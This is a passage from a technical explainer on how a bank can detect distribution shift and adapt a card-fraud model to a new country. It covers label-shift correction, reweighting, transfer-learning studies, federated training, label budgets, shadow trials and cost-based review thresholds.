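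With a suitable kernel, this distance can detect changed combinations, but it depends heavily on how the bank defines similarity. If amounts range from 1 to 10,000 and all other features from 0 to 1, the amount will dominate the distance. The distance is also a single number, so the bank still has to find out which payments caused it.

To check whether A's data cover a particular payment in B, which none of these distances shows directly, the bank can measure how far the payment is from its tenth-nearest neighbour in the training data. It first does this for held-out payments from A and notes the distance that only 1% of them exceed. If 6% of the payments in B exceed that distance, at least 5% of B's payments are probably of kinds that A's data hardly cover. Sorting the payments beyond that distance by merchant type might show that most are wallet top-ups.

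The bank also needs enough similar payments from A to estimate their fraud rate. If it has n such payments and none was fraudulent, the 95% upper limit for the rate is about 3/n, so it would need around 600 to rule out a rate of 0.5%, even in A. A payment with ten close neighbours in the data from A can still belong to a type whose risk is largely unknown.

### Comparing how the model uses the features

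Some differences between regions don't affect the model, because it ignores the features involved. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares explanations of the predictions. It uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction into a contribution from each feature. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value.

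The bank would calculate these contributions for held-out payments from A and new payments from B, then train a region classifier on them instead of on the original features. If the AUC is near 0.5, A's model uses the features in much the same way in both countries. If it is higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features account for the difference.

The method can detect differences that cancel out in the final score. Suppose gift-card purchases raise the scores of B's customers as often as unusual hours raise those of A's. The scores could then have the same distribution in both countries, even though the reasons for them differ.

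In one test, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 cases with two unrelated features and another 50,000 in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each feature found no significant difference between the two sets, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. Tests on the features' contributions to the model's predictions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The model had learned to multiply the two features, so each one's contribution depended on the value of the other.

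Mougan Navarro (2025), the lead researcher of the 2023 paper, repeats this in a thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, with a gradually increasing correlation between the features. The table shows how closely each indicator followed the increase. Its last column is for a second experiment, in which people from an ethnic group absent from the training data made up a growing share of US income data.

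| Indicator | Correlation with the size of the shift, simulated data | Correlation with the share of the new group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on single features | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Model's uncertainty estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Region classifier on features | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Region classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Region classifier on explanations | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The simulated shift probably understates how well an ordinary region classifier can do. The classifier appears to have been a logistic regression, which mainly detects changes in averages, and the averages didn't change. Boosted trees might have found the new correlation. In the second experiment, the simple tests did as well as the explanations, so the bank has little reason to start with the more complicated method.

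The California experiment is closer to the bank's problem. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on 2014 census-survey data from California to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes. They then compared the model's explanations for people in California in 2014 with those for people in each state in 2018. California in 2018 was the most similar, and its remaining difference from 2014 gives a rough idea of how much change came from time alone. Puerto Rico, a US territory included in the survey, differed most, mainly because of citizenship.

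Mougan Navarro reports that Puerto Rico also stood out when the task was to predict employment or whether someone had moved house. For commuting time, Kansas is the most different state in the thesis, which contradicts the earlier paper, so the ranking of states for that task is uncertain. The AUC also depends on the choice of models. For one shift in the income data, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across combinations of prediction model and region classifier, so the bank can't use one fixed alarm threshold for all combinations.

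Puerto Rico's high AUC doesn't show that the predictions there were worse, because the method uses no labels from the new region. For the same reason, the method can't detect a concept shift, such as the stolen-card tests at petrol stations that look like region A's ordinary payments. Mougan Navarro shows with simulated data that explanations can reveal such a change once a second model has been trained on labels from the new region.

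### How common concept shift is in tabular data

This blind spot matters less for photographs, where concept shift is often rare because a dog looks much the same in any collection. Mougan and colleagues point out that one can't assume concept shift is rare in tabular data, and give the example of shopping before, during and after the pandemic.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced a test collection called WhyShift. They examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that the most common kind was a change in the relation between features and outcome. One cause of such changes is missing variables, like the unrecorded device in the earlier example.

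Researchers choose such datasets partly because models fail on them, so results on these datasets don't show how likely a concept shift is in a new country. But the results do make it unreasonable for the bank to assume there won't be one. Fraudsters also adapt to local rules, which is another reason to expect a shift.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods nevertheless use unlabelled data to estimate how well a model works in a new region. Accuracy is not very useful here, because a model that calls every payment legitimate is right 99.9% of the time in A. The bank would want to know the model's precision, the share of its alerts that are frauds.

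One method, thresholded confidence, starts with labelled cases from the home region. Suppose A's model raises 1,000 alerts in A, of which 300 are frauds. The bank finds the score that exactly 300 of those alerts exceed, for example 40%. If 36% of the alerts in B score above 40%, the bank estimates that the model's precision in B is 36%.

This works if alerts with the same score are as likely to be right in B as in A. Label shift alone breaks that assumption. Suppose the alerts in A consist of these groups, and B has five times as many frauds for the same number of payments.

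| Score of the alert | Frauds / legitimate in A | Frauds / legitimate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | 200 / 100 | 1,000 / 100 |
| Below 40% | 100 / 600 | 500 / 600 |
| All alerts | 300 / 700 | 1,500 / 700 |

Half of the 2,200 alerts in B exceed 40%, so the estimated precision is 50%. The true precision is 68%, so the method underestimates it in this case. If the bank knew that only the fraud rate had changed, it could correct the scores.

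Concept shift can make the method far too optimistic. If B's alerts have the same scores as A's, the estimate stays at 30%, even when the suspicious-looking payments are a local habit and none is fraudulent. The real frauds could be among payments that never trigger an alert.

Another method, which Baek and colleagues proposed in 2022 for neural networks, uses agreement between models. The bank trains several models on A's data and measures how often each pair makes the same decision within each region. Measuring agreement requires no labels. The bank then assumes that accuracy changes between the regions in the same way as agreement does. In the simplest case, if every pair agrees on 90% of a group of payments in A and 80% of the same group in B, the bank would expect accuracy to be about ten percentage points lower in B.

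That assumption is reasonable if unfamiliar inputs cause both the disagreements and the errors. Under concept shift, however, models that have learned the same outdated relation can make the same errors. They have all learned from A's labels that small payments at petrol stations are safe, so they agree on these payments in B as often as in A, and the estimated accuracy doesn't fall.

A better formula can't solve this. Suppose B's data contain 100,000 small late-night payments at petrol stations, of which 100 are fraudulent in one version of B and 5,000 in another. If the recorded features are identical in both versions, any method that uses only these features and A's labels must give the same estimate for both. Mougan and colleagues accordingly conclude that performance loss can be predicted with reasonable reliability only under specific assumptions, such as no concept shift.

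A poor estimate is still a good reason for the bank to investigate early, but a good estimate doesn't justify letting A's model block payments in B. The bank should use some of its first investigations to check payments that look unfamiliar in its comparisons. It should use others to check a random sample of the payments that look just like those in A, because only labels can reveal a concept shift among these.

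## Adapting the model to the new region

The bank can start adapting A's model before it has any fraud labels from B if it assumes that the two countries differ in only one way. Once it has labels, it can drop that assumption. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that need no labels from B.

| Method | Labels from B | What it can repair | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-shift correction | None | A different overall fraud rate | Frauds or honest payments look different in B |
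| Reweighting home data | None | A different mix of payments | Kinds of payment that are rare or absent in A |
| Aligning representations | None or a few | Features whose values differ but whose meaning doesn't | The same features mean something else in B |
| Recalibration | Dozens of frauds | Scores that are too high or too low | A wrong ranking |
| Fine-tuning, or training on both regions | Usually more | Concept shift that the labels cover | Few labels, or misleading home data |
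| Local training | Most | Any shift | Too few frauds to learn from |

### Correcting the scores for a new fraud rate

Under label shift, where only the fraud rate differs, Bayes' rule gives

odds in B = odds in A × [π_B/(1 − π_B)] / [π_A/(1 − π_A)],

where the odds are p/(1 − p) and π_A and π_B are the two fraud rates. When the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the odds of every payment go up by a factor of 5.02. A score of 0.10 has odds of 0.111, which become 0.558, a probability of about 0.36.

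The correction leaves the AUC unchanged, but it changes decisions. With the costs assumed earlier, 100 euros for an approved fraud and 5 for a declined honest payment, the bank should decline any payment with a fraud risk above 4.8%. Under this label shift, a payment in B reaches that risk when A's model scores it at 1.0%. The bank makes the same decisions whether it corrects every score or lowers its threshold to 1.0%.

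*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out that π_A has to be the fraud rate in the model's training data. If the bank trained on all frauds but only one in a hundred legitimate payments, that rate is 9.1%, and the factor is 0.05 instead of 5. A raw score of 0.10 then means a fraud risk of about 0.6% in B. Using 0.1%, the fraud rate among all payments in A, would give 36%.

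### Estimating the new rate without labels

The bank can estimate π_B from the share of B's payments that A's model flags. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) sets out the method for any number of classes, which uses the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often it assigns each true class to each predicted one. With two classes the calculation is short. If the model flags a share r of frauds and a share b of legitimate payments at home, and a share f of all payments in B, then

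π_B = (f − b)/(r − b).

The simple model flags every gift-card payment, which in A means 50.1% of frauds and 0.45% of legitimate payments. If B differed from A only in its fraud rate of 0.5%, gift-card shops would receive about 0.70% of payments there, and the formula would give (0.70 − 0.45)/(50.1 − 0.45), which is 0.5%.

Suppose the extra fraud comes from covariate shift, as in the earlier example where gift-card shops receive 4.5% of B's payments. The formula gives a fraud rate of about 8%, sixteen times the true rate. Because fraud is so rare, the estimate rises sharply when honest customers buy a few more gift cards, and it can be negative when they buy fewer. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026), which calculates confidence regions for the ratio of the new class rates to the old ones, sets negative values to zero, as is usual. A bank shouldn't take a fraud rate of zero literally.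 It can repeat the calculation with several thresholds, and if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the fraud rate isn't the only thing that has changed.

The other common method, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the scores themselves. The bank corrects every score in B with a guess for π_B, averages the corrected scores, takes the average as its next guess, and repeats. For the gift-card model under label shift, the guesses rise from 0.10% to 0.12% and then 0.14%, and are close to 0.5% after a few dozen rounds. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that the objective EM maximises has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. In its tests, EM outperformed two methods based on the confusion matrix, but only after the scores were suitably calibrated.

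*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* warns that EM doesn't reliably converge on the true rate when the model is miscalibrated, no matter how many payments there are. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that a newer method gives better results than EM, but the tests used small images of digits and everyday objects, where no class is nearly as rare as fraud.

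### Reweighting home data for a different mix of payments

Under covariate shift, each kind of payment has the same chance of each outcome in A and B, but the mix of payments differs. The bank can correct for this by retraining its model with each record from A weighted by that kind of payment's share in B divided by its share in A. In the gift-card example, gift-card payments get a weight of 9 and all others 0.96. When there are many features, the bank can get the weights from its region classifier's odds that a record came from B.

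The weights make no difference to a model that estimates a separate fraud rate for each kind of payment, because all records of the same kind get the same weight. They help a simpler model that can't fit every kind accurately, because they make it fit the kinds that are common in B more closely.

The cost is a loss of precision. Suppose the bank has 10,000 home records, 1% of them with a weight of 50 and the rest with a weight of 0.5. Their effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative, is

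(Σw)²/Σw² = 9,950²/252,475 ≈ 392.

Standard errors are therefore about five times as large as 10,000 records would suggest. If just one honest payment among the 100 heavily weighted records is mislabeled as fraud, the estimated fraud rate for B rises by 50/9,950, or 0.5 percentage points, which is as much as B's entire fraud rate.

Capping the weights at 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 2,800. But the heavily weighted records would then make up only 17% of the weighted data, while similar payments make up about half of B's payments. The bank cannot weight wallet top-ups at all, because A has none.

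### What the first labels can do

Recalibration needs the fewest labels. The bank keeps A's model and fits two numbers, a and b, in

ln(odds in B) = a + b × ln(odds in A).

With b fixed at 1, this is the label-shift correction, except that the factor now comes from real outcomes. Fifty frauds are enough to estimate that factor to within about 30%. If b is below 1, extreme scores move towards the middle, which helps when A's model separates frauds from legitimate payments less well in B. As long as b is positive, the ranking of payments doesn't change, so small payments at petrol stations still rank low even if thieves in B use them to test stolen cards.

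The bank has to change the model to change the ranking. Fine-tuning trains A's model further on labelled payments from B. Training on both regions pools the two datasets and usually adds a feature for the country, which lets the model learn where the countries differ.

Aligning representations means training a network so that its internal summaries of payments have similar distributions in both countries. One version trains a second network to guess the country from these summaries and penalises the first when the guess is right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-inspired Subdomain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer*, warn that frauds from one country can end up aligned with honest payments from the other. This is hard to avoid when fraud rates differ. For example, frauds might make up 0.1% of payments in A and 0.5% in B. If the summaries separate A's frauds from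 its honest payments, matching the two distributions perfectly puts at least four fifths of B's frauds among A's honest payments.

### Worldline's move between two countries

*Transfer Learning Strategies for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lebichot, Verhelst and colleagues, 2021) compared 15 such methods on real payments. The researchers came from the Université Libre de Bruxelles and Worldline, a payment company that wanted to reuse a fraud detector from one European country in a neighbouring one. They had about 143 million online card payments from the home country, 0.13% of them fraudulent, and 60 million from the new country, 0.21% of them fraudulent. Both datasets covered the same 183 days and had the same 23 features.

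The researchers trained on the first 91 days, tuned on the next ten and tested on the last 82. Their main measure was the number of compromised cards among each day's first 100 alerts, about as many as Worldline's investigators can check in a day. They repeated the comparison with different shares of the new country's labels, from all of them down to one in 10,000.

With all the labels, most methods performed similarly. With few or no labels, the best method was a naive Bayes classifier trained only on data from the home country. For each feature, this classifier records how often each range of values occurs among frauds and among honest payments, then multiplies the results across features. The kind of model mattered a great deal, since a neural network trained on the same home data and reused unchanged performed worst.

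Lebichot and colleagues suggest that naive Bayes is robust because most recorded features are effects of the fraud, not its causes. For example, a thief chooses the amount and hour of a transaction. It therefore makes sense to model the distribution of features given fraud, as naive Bayes does, and this distribution stays the same under label shift. The researchers also tried adding known frauds from the new country and modelling some features jointly, but neither improved the results significantly.

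With more labels, methods that used data from both countries began to outperform naive Bayes. One method pooled the data and added a country flag. It worked best when the researchers first converted each home feature to the new country's distribution, so that a 90th-percentile amount at home became the 90th-percentile amount in the new country. TrAdaBoost, which repeatedly reduces the weight of home records that the model gets wrong, was the best tree-based method when there were many labels but among the worst when there were few.

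Lebichot and colleagues recommend averaging the naive Bayes score with the score of a classifier trained on both countries. In their tests, this combination did at least as well as either method alone at every share of labels. As labels increased, the best weighting generally shifted toward the two-country classifier. They tuned the weighting on ten days of payments, but a bank with a handful of frauds would have much less data for tuning.

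They counted every payment without a label as legitimate, which probably made local training look worse than it would with a small, clean sample. At the lowest shares, nearly all the frauds in the new country's training data had the wrong label. A bank can avoid this by training only on older payments, as with late chargebacks. Fraud also rises more at the invented bank, fivefold instead of 1.6-fold. Since the alerts depend only on the ranking, the comparison doesn't show whether any of the methods gave correct probabilities.

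*Transfer Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Siblini, Coter and colleagues, 2021) describes how Worldline took this research into production. It reports that the combination improved detection by about 15% over a home model reused without adaptation. The project had two use cases, moving between countries and moving from online payments to shop terminals. The dataset, with around 140 million home payments and 60 million new ones, matches the country study, but the paper doesn't break the 15% down by use case. The finding about scarce labels comes from the country study, because the group's earlier work on shop terminals used fully labelled data.

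Worldline treats the combination as a temporary solution. Once it has collected enough labels in a new country, it trains a model on them in the ordinary way.

### When home data make the model worse

Negative transfer occurs when adding home data makes a model perform worse in the new region than training on local data alone. Chen and colleagues found it in data from a cross-border e-commerce company. They paired two established markets with two newly opened ones. The established markets each had more than 180,000 payment histories, while the new ones had about 3,800 and 2,900.

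| Method | AUC, first pair | AUPRC, first pair | AUC, second pair | AUPRC, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 0.712 | 0.319 | 0.632 | 0.109 |
| Fine-tuning the home model | 0.664 | 0.260 | 0.593 | 0.135 |
| Aligning all payments together | 0.748 | 0.371 | 0.612 | 0.145 |
| Aligning matched groups of payments | 0.785 | 0.481 | 0.675 | 0.165 |

In the first pair, fine-tuning produced an AUC about 5 points lower than local training, although both used the same type of network. Chen and colleagues' method performed best. It divides payments into groups by time of day and by whether the customer used a credit card, then aligns each group in the new country with the most similar groups from the home country. Grouping payments only by whether they were fraudulent lowered the AUC from 0.785 to 0.752. Much of the gain therefore came from knowing which distinctions matter in fraud.

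For the second pair, fine-tuning lowered the AUC but raised the AUPRC, so whether it counts as negative transfer depends on the measure. The local model's AUPRC of 0.109 is close to what random scores would achieve, because between 7.5% and 11% of the payments in these datasets were fraudulent. Those shares are far above fraud rates in live payments. At a fraud rate of 0.5%, the invented bank would need tens of thousands of labelled payments to have as many frauds as the smaller of these new countries had in about 3,000.

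The amount of local data can decide whether transfer helps. Chen and colleagues also used a model from Chengdu to predict taxi demand in the Chinese city of Xi'an. With one day of local data, the fine-tuned model had a typical error of 11.2, compared with 14.2 for a model trained only on local data. With three days, the local model's error fell to 8.4, below the fine-tuned model's 9.2. A bank that fine-tunes A's model should therefore also retrain a local model each time new labels arrive and compare the two on the same held-out payments.

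### Moving trees instead of data

Privacy rules or contracts may prevent the bank from combining records from A and B, but it can often still transfer a model trained on one region's records to the other. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adapted Tree Boosting for Transfer Learning*, using nearly 5 million card payments from an e-commerce platform's marketplaces in five countries. The home country had 1,872 frauds, a rate of 0.152%. The other four together had 1,002, at rates from 0.006% to 0.047%. The researchers used 30% of the data from those four countries for training.

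They first trained a few boosted trees on home data. Then they revised each tree with data from the new countries, keeping the features it tests but recalculating the cut-offs and leaf scores. In the first tree, the top cut-off rose from about 141,000 to 440,000. Where a branch contained too few new payments to recalculate anything, they multiplied its home score by 0.1. Finally, they trained more trees on the new data alone.

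When the riskiest ten-thousandth of payments were flagged, local training alone caught 16.1% of all frauds. The revised trees caught 18.0%, a relative gain of 11.6%, and raised the AUC by less than one point. But unrevised home trees followed by the same local training caught 17.7%. The test data contained about 700 frauds, so the transfer found roughly 13 more than local training alone, and only two of those were due to the revision. Fang and colleagues report the best of many settings, so a difference of two frauds could easily be chance.

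Continuing to train the home region's boosted trees on payments from the new countries improved the model nearly as much as the more complicated method did, so a bank that already uses boosted trees can try this first.

### Pretraining on payments without labels

Unlabeled payments can also improve a model. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that the payment company Ant International pretrains on payment histories without fraud labels. The model learns to match the beginning of a history with a summary of what the customer did next. The company then fine-tunes it with fraud labels from a single business.

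The table shows the share of frauds the model caught when it flagged 0.5% of payments, for a global marketplace and for a pool of other merchants. In each cell, the first figure is for 10% of the business's labels and the second for 25%.

| Histories used for pretraining | Marketplace | Merchant pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% / 5.7% | 4.7% / 5.0% |
| The business's own | 6.0% / 7.9% | 6.1% / 7.9% |
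| The other business's | 6.0% / 8.7% | 8.7% / 6.9% |

Pretraining on the other business helped in all four cases, but the results are noisy. In the merchant pool, the model pretrained on the marketplace caught fewer frauds with 25% of the labels than with 10%, which is hard to explain except by chance.

The gain was largest for AlipayHK, which had only 732 frauds in its training data. The pretrained model caught 28% of frauds using a tenth of AlipayHK's labels, while a model trained from scratch on all the labels caught 10%. Han and colleagues also tested a business whose histories they had excluded from pretraining, and the pretrained model's AUC there was 5.2 points higher than that of a model trained from scratch. These are the company's own results, and they concern moves between businesses, which may or may not be in different countries. They suggest that the invented bank could use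 its unlabelled payments from B in the first weeks, although it would need a very large collection of histories to build such a model itself.

### Federated training

In federated training, several institutions train one model without exchanging records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the parameters to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. Panth and Nigam (2026) argue in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* that this is useful even when every bank has plenty of data, because a criminal can split one large transfer into hundreds of small ones across a dozen banks, and no single bank will see anything unusual.

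In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each and fraud rates between 0.50% and 0.60%. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Models trained at single banks averaged 0.643, the federated model scored 0.903, and a model trained on all the records together scored 0.925.

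Much of this gain comes from the design of the simulation. Each bank's training data contained only some types of fraud, but the test covered all types, so the local models were tested on types missing from their training data. Fixed rules generated the frauds, which makes a type easy to recognise once it appears in any bank's training data. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their data include no criminals who adapt and no uncertain labels.

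Keeping payment records local doesn't by itself prevent someone from inferring details of individual payments from the shared parameters. Roth and colleagues therefore also added random noise during training to limit how much any one payment could influence the model. In a longer run, moderate protection lowered the F1 score from 0.920 to 0.879, and strong protection lowered it to 0.791.

In the simulated money-laundering data, Zheng and colleagues found that models detected more laundering when the institutions exchanged parameters at moderate intervals than at very short or very long ones.

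The ordinary average is also a poor fit for a bank entering a new country, because it usually weights each participant by its number of records. If A contributes 10 million payments and B 100,000, B's parameters get a weight of about 1%, and the shared model will mostly reflect fraud in A. The bank would still have to fine-tune or recalibrate it with labels from B.

### Which payments to label first

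Investigators can label only a few payments, so the bank has to choose carefully which ones. A popular rule called BALD picks the payment whose label would give the most information about the model's parameters, but that information can be useless for the predictions the bank cares about.

Suppose the bank is unsure about two things in B. The first is the fraud rate for wallet top-ups, which is either 90% or 10%, as in the earlier example. The second is whether one watch dealer with a few customers a month is a front for thieves, in which case all its payments are fraudulent, or honest, in which case none are. The bank gives each possibility a probability of one half and has no reason to think the two questions are connected.

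A label from the watch dealer answers the second question and so provides 0.693 nats of information about the model. A label for a top-up provides only 0.368 nats, because even an honest top-up business has some fraud. BALD therefore selects the watch dealer, but that label doesn't change the prediction for the next top-up. As shown earlier, a top-up label would reduce the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction from 0.368 to 0.146 nats.

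Young's formula for the value of an observation, described earlier, avoids this mistake because it subtracts the information a label would still give to someone who already knew the outcome to be predicted. The value is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 nats for the watch dealer and 0.368 − 0.146 = 0.222 nats for the top-up. A fraud team can't calculate these quantities exactly for a real model, but it can still ask how many future payments a label would help to score and how much money is at stake in them. If top-ups make up 5% of B's payments, they should have a much higher priority for labelling than the watch dealer.

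The bank also needs examples of fraud to learn from, and 1,000 random payments in B would contain only about five. The detector described earlier has a precision of about 29% in B, so 1,000 of its alerts would include about 290 frauds. The bank would learn a lot from these about the frauds that A's model flags, but nothing about the frauds it misses. So the bank should use only some of its investigations on alerts, and the rest on the unfamiliar payments and the random sample recommended earlier.

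It must record how likely each payment was to be chosen, because otherwise it can't use the labels to estimate fraud rates. If it labels one in ten top-ups and one in 1,000 other payments, a million payments might give it 5,000 labelled top-ups, each representing ten payments, and 950 others, each representing 1,000. These 5,950 labels would estimate B's overall fraud rate only about as precisely as 1,050 labels chosen at random, but they include far more top-ups than the 300 or so in a random sample of the same size.

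## Trial, decision thresholds, human review and monitoring

Before the adapted model may approve or block payments in country B, the bank should test it on live payments in shadow mode. The model scores every payment as it arrives, and the bank records the score and the decision the model would have made, while the bank's existing rules and investigators make the real decisions. Tax and colleagues recommend shadow mode as one way to introduce a model safely. Another is canary testing, in which the model first acts on a small group of users whom the company watches closely.

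The bank should freeze the model and its threshold before the trial's outcomes arrive, because a threshold chosen to suit those outcomes will look better than it is. A shadow trial can't show how criminals will respond to the model, since the model doesn't block any of their payments. The bank will only see that in a canary test.

### How many frauds the trial needs

Suppose the bank expects the model to flag about 80% of frauds and wants to measure this detection rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of frauds it needs is

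n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

Only frauds count towards this number, because the detection rate is the share of frauds detected. To find 246 frauds among random payments, the bank would need labels for about 246,000 payments at A's fraud rate of 0.1%, or about 49,000 at B's rate of 0.5%. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple these numbers.

Measuring precision takes far fewer labels. If about 29% of the alerts in B are frauds, as in the earlier example, labelling 315 random alerts is enough to measure that share to within 5 percentage points. The bank will therefore be able to estimate how many of its alerts are false long before it can estimate how many frauds it misses.

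If investigators have to supply the labels, 49,000 payments is too many. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud teams that spend up to twenty minutes checking the cheques behind one alert. At twenty minutes each, 49,000 reviews would take more than 16,000 hours.

The bank can reduce the number by labelling more of the high-scoring payments and weighting the labels as before. In the table, the model flags 4,000 of the 5,000 frauds in a million payments. Most of the other 1,000 score just below the threshold.

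| Payments in B (invented) | Number | Frauds | Labels | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13,950 | 4,000 | 1,400 | 10 |
| Next-highest scores | 50,000 | 800 | 5,300 | 9.4 |
| All others | 936,050 | 200 | 11,600 | 81 |

These 18,300 labels give the same 5-point margin as 49,000 random ones. The reduction comes mainly from the middle group. If the bank only distinguished flagged from unflagged payments, it would still need about 43,000 labels, because it would have to search for missed frauds among nearly a million payments.

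But the design depends on the model ranking the missed frauds fairly high, which is uncertain in a new country. If 600 of the 1,000 missed frauds were in the lowest group instead of 200, the margin would grow to about 7 points. Even with 200, the bank can expect only two or three frauds among its 11,600 labels in that group, each counting for 81, and there is an 8% chance that it will find none. Investigators could instead label only the two higher groups, and the bank could wait for chargebacks from the lowest one, where it can use every approved payment instead of a sample.

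### How late chargebacks delay the result

Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, as Tax and colleagues note, so the bank knows when its labels are final. If the deadline is 120 days and B produces 50,000 payments a week, one week of payments is enough for the trial, but the bank has to wait another 17 weeks for the final detection rate.

An early estimate of the detection rate is likely to be too high. Suppose the week's payments include 250 frauds, of which the model flagged 200. After a month, investigators have confirmed all 200, but only 25 of the 50 missed frauds have led to chargebacks. The detection rate appears to be 200/225, or 89%, but is actually 200/250, or 80%. Records of how quickly chargebacks arrived in A would help to correct this only if customers and card issuers in B act about as fast.

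### The cost of a wrong decision

Suppose a review by an investigator costs 5 euros and always gives the right answer, and an approved fraud costs 200 euros. If p is the probability of fraud, approving the payment has an expected cost of 200p. A review is cheaper when

200p > 5, so p > 5/200 = 0.025.

The bank should therefore review payments with a fraud risk above 2.5%. This risk has to be the probability in B, so the bank must first correct A's scores as described earlier. The threshold depends on the amount at risk, and is 25% if the bank can lose 20 euros and 0.25% if it can lose 2,000.

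A third option is to decline the payment without a review. If declining an honest payment costs 40 euros, the expected cost of declining is 40(1 − p) euros, which is less than the 5-euro cost of a review when p exceeds 87.5%. The bank would then approve payments with a fraud probability below 2.5%, decline those above 87.5% and review the rest. If declining an honest payment cost 5 euros, as earlier examples assumed, a review would never be worthwhile, because the expected cost of declining would never exceed 5 euros.

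Real investigators make mistakes. If they miss 10% of frauds and wrongly decline 2% of honest payments, the expected cost of a review becomes

5 + 0.1 × 200p + 0.02 × 40(1 − p) = 5.80 + 19.20p,

and the threshold for a review rises from 2.5% to 3.2%. *READY or Not* (2026) accordingly treats human review as part of the system under test, and measures the reliability of people and model together. The bank should do the same in its trial by giving investigators some payments whose outcome it already knows.

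Some costs are hard to state in euros. Tax and colleagues mention damage to a company's reputation, and call for guidelines on including such costs. They also describe choosing a threshold without calibrated probabilities, by trying many thresholds on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. To do this, the bank would need outcomes for payments on both sides of every threshold it tries, including payments it would normally block.

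### When only the average probability matters

In these calculations, the expected cost is a straight-line function of p, so disagreement between the models doesn't change it if their average prediction stays the same. Suppose five models all give one payment a 2% risk of fraud. For another payment, four models give 0% and one gives 10%, which also averages 2%. If the bank trusts all five models equally, approving either payment has an expected cost of 4 euros, less than the cost of a review, so the bank should approve both.

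This is the decision-based approach of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which mentions minimising the worst-case loss as an alternative. A bank that followed the most pessimistic model would review the second payment, because a 10% risk has an expected cost of 20 euros. But if the bank applied this rule to every payment, a single badly trained model could flag enough of them to take up all the investigators' time.

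The difference between the two payments matters once the bank expects many similar ones. Suppose the second payment is one of 10,000 wallet top-ups, and there is a one-in-five chance that 10% of them are fraudulent and a four-in-five chance that none are. Approving all of them has an expected cost of 40,000 euros. The bank could first review 50 of them for 250 euros, then review the rest if it finds any fraud and approve the rest if it finds none. If the true rate is 10%, the 50 will almost certainly include a fraud. The expected cost of this plan is about 10,400 euros. If the bank already knew that the rate was exactly 2%, it would learn nothing useful from the 50 reviews, and approving everything would still have an expected cost of 40,000 euros.

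As with the phone resellers, an uncertain rate also widens the range of possible losses. The bank will have either no frauds or about 1,000, which would cost it 200,000 euros. A bank that could not absorb that loss should not decide on the average alone.

Epistemic errors can also harm the same customers repeatedly. Suppose people who have recently moved to B pay in ways that A's data hardly cover, and the model gives their payments a 5% risk when the true rate is 0.5%. All their payments then go to review, so someone who uses a card 30 times a month faces 30 delays. Errors due to chance would affect many different customers instead. Tax and colleagues note that online companies often don't record attributes such as race, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect, and that fraudsters can fake other attributes, such as the country they connect from.

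### Choosing which payments to send to an investigator

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the trade-off between errors and rejected cases back to Chow's work in 1970. In selective prediction, a model rejects the cases where its predictions are least certain, with a fixed penalty for each rejection. In learning to defer, the model also takes into account how good a particular person is at each kind of case, so it may keep a difficult case instead of referring it if that person would do no better.

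*Uncertainty* can mean total or epistemic uncertainty here, and the two can select different cases. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* gives formulas for a linear model whose noise varies with the input x:

total uncertainty = v(x) + xᵀΣx.

The noise v(x) is aleatoric, and the term xᵀΣx is epistemic. Σ describes how uncertain the model's coefficients are, and xᵀΣx is large for inputs unlike the training data. A total-uncertainty rule refers both noisy and unfamiliar cases, while an epistemic rule refers only unfamiliar ones. In the bank's example, the total-uncertainty rule would refer payments at both gift-card shops and phone resellers, because about 10% of payments at each are fraudulent. The epistemic rule would refer only those at phone resellers, for which the bank has 20 past payments.

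Tax and colleagues favour the epistemic rule, arguing that delaying a decision makes sense only if the uncertainty can be expected to fall. This is convincing if the investigator has only the model's inputs. But an investigator can call the cardholder or look up details that the bank doesn't record, which can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty. A gift-card payment with a 10% risk has an expected loss of 20 euros, so a 5-euro phone call that settles the matter is worthwhile even if the bank is sure of the 10% estimate.

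The experiments support using total uncertainty when the aim is to avoid errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared the rules on CoverType, a dataset for predicting forest type, by measuring the loss on the remaining cases as the model rejected more of them. Rejecting on total uncertainty worked best, as expected from the earlier argument about abstention. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports the same result for CoverType and similar behaviour on a dataset of poker hands, but the two papers describe these tests in almost the same words, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

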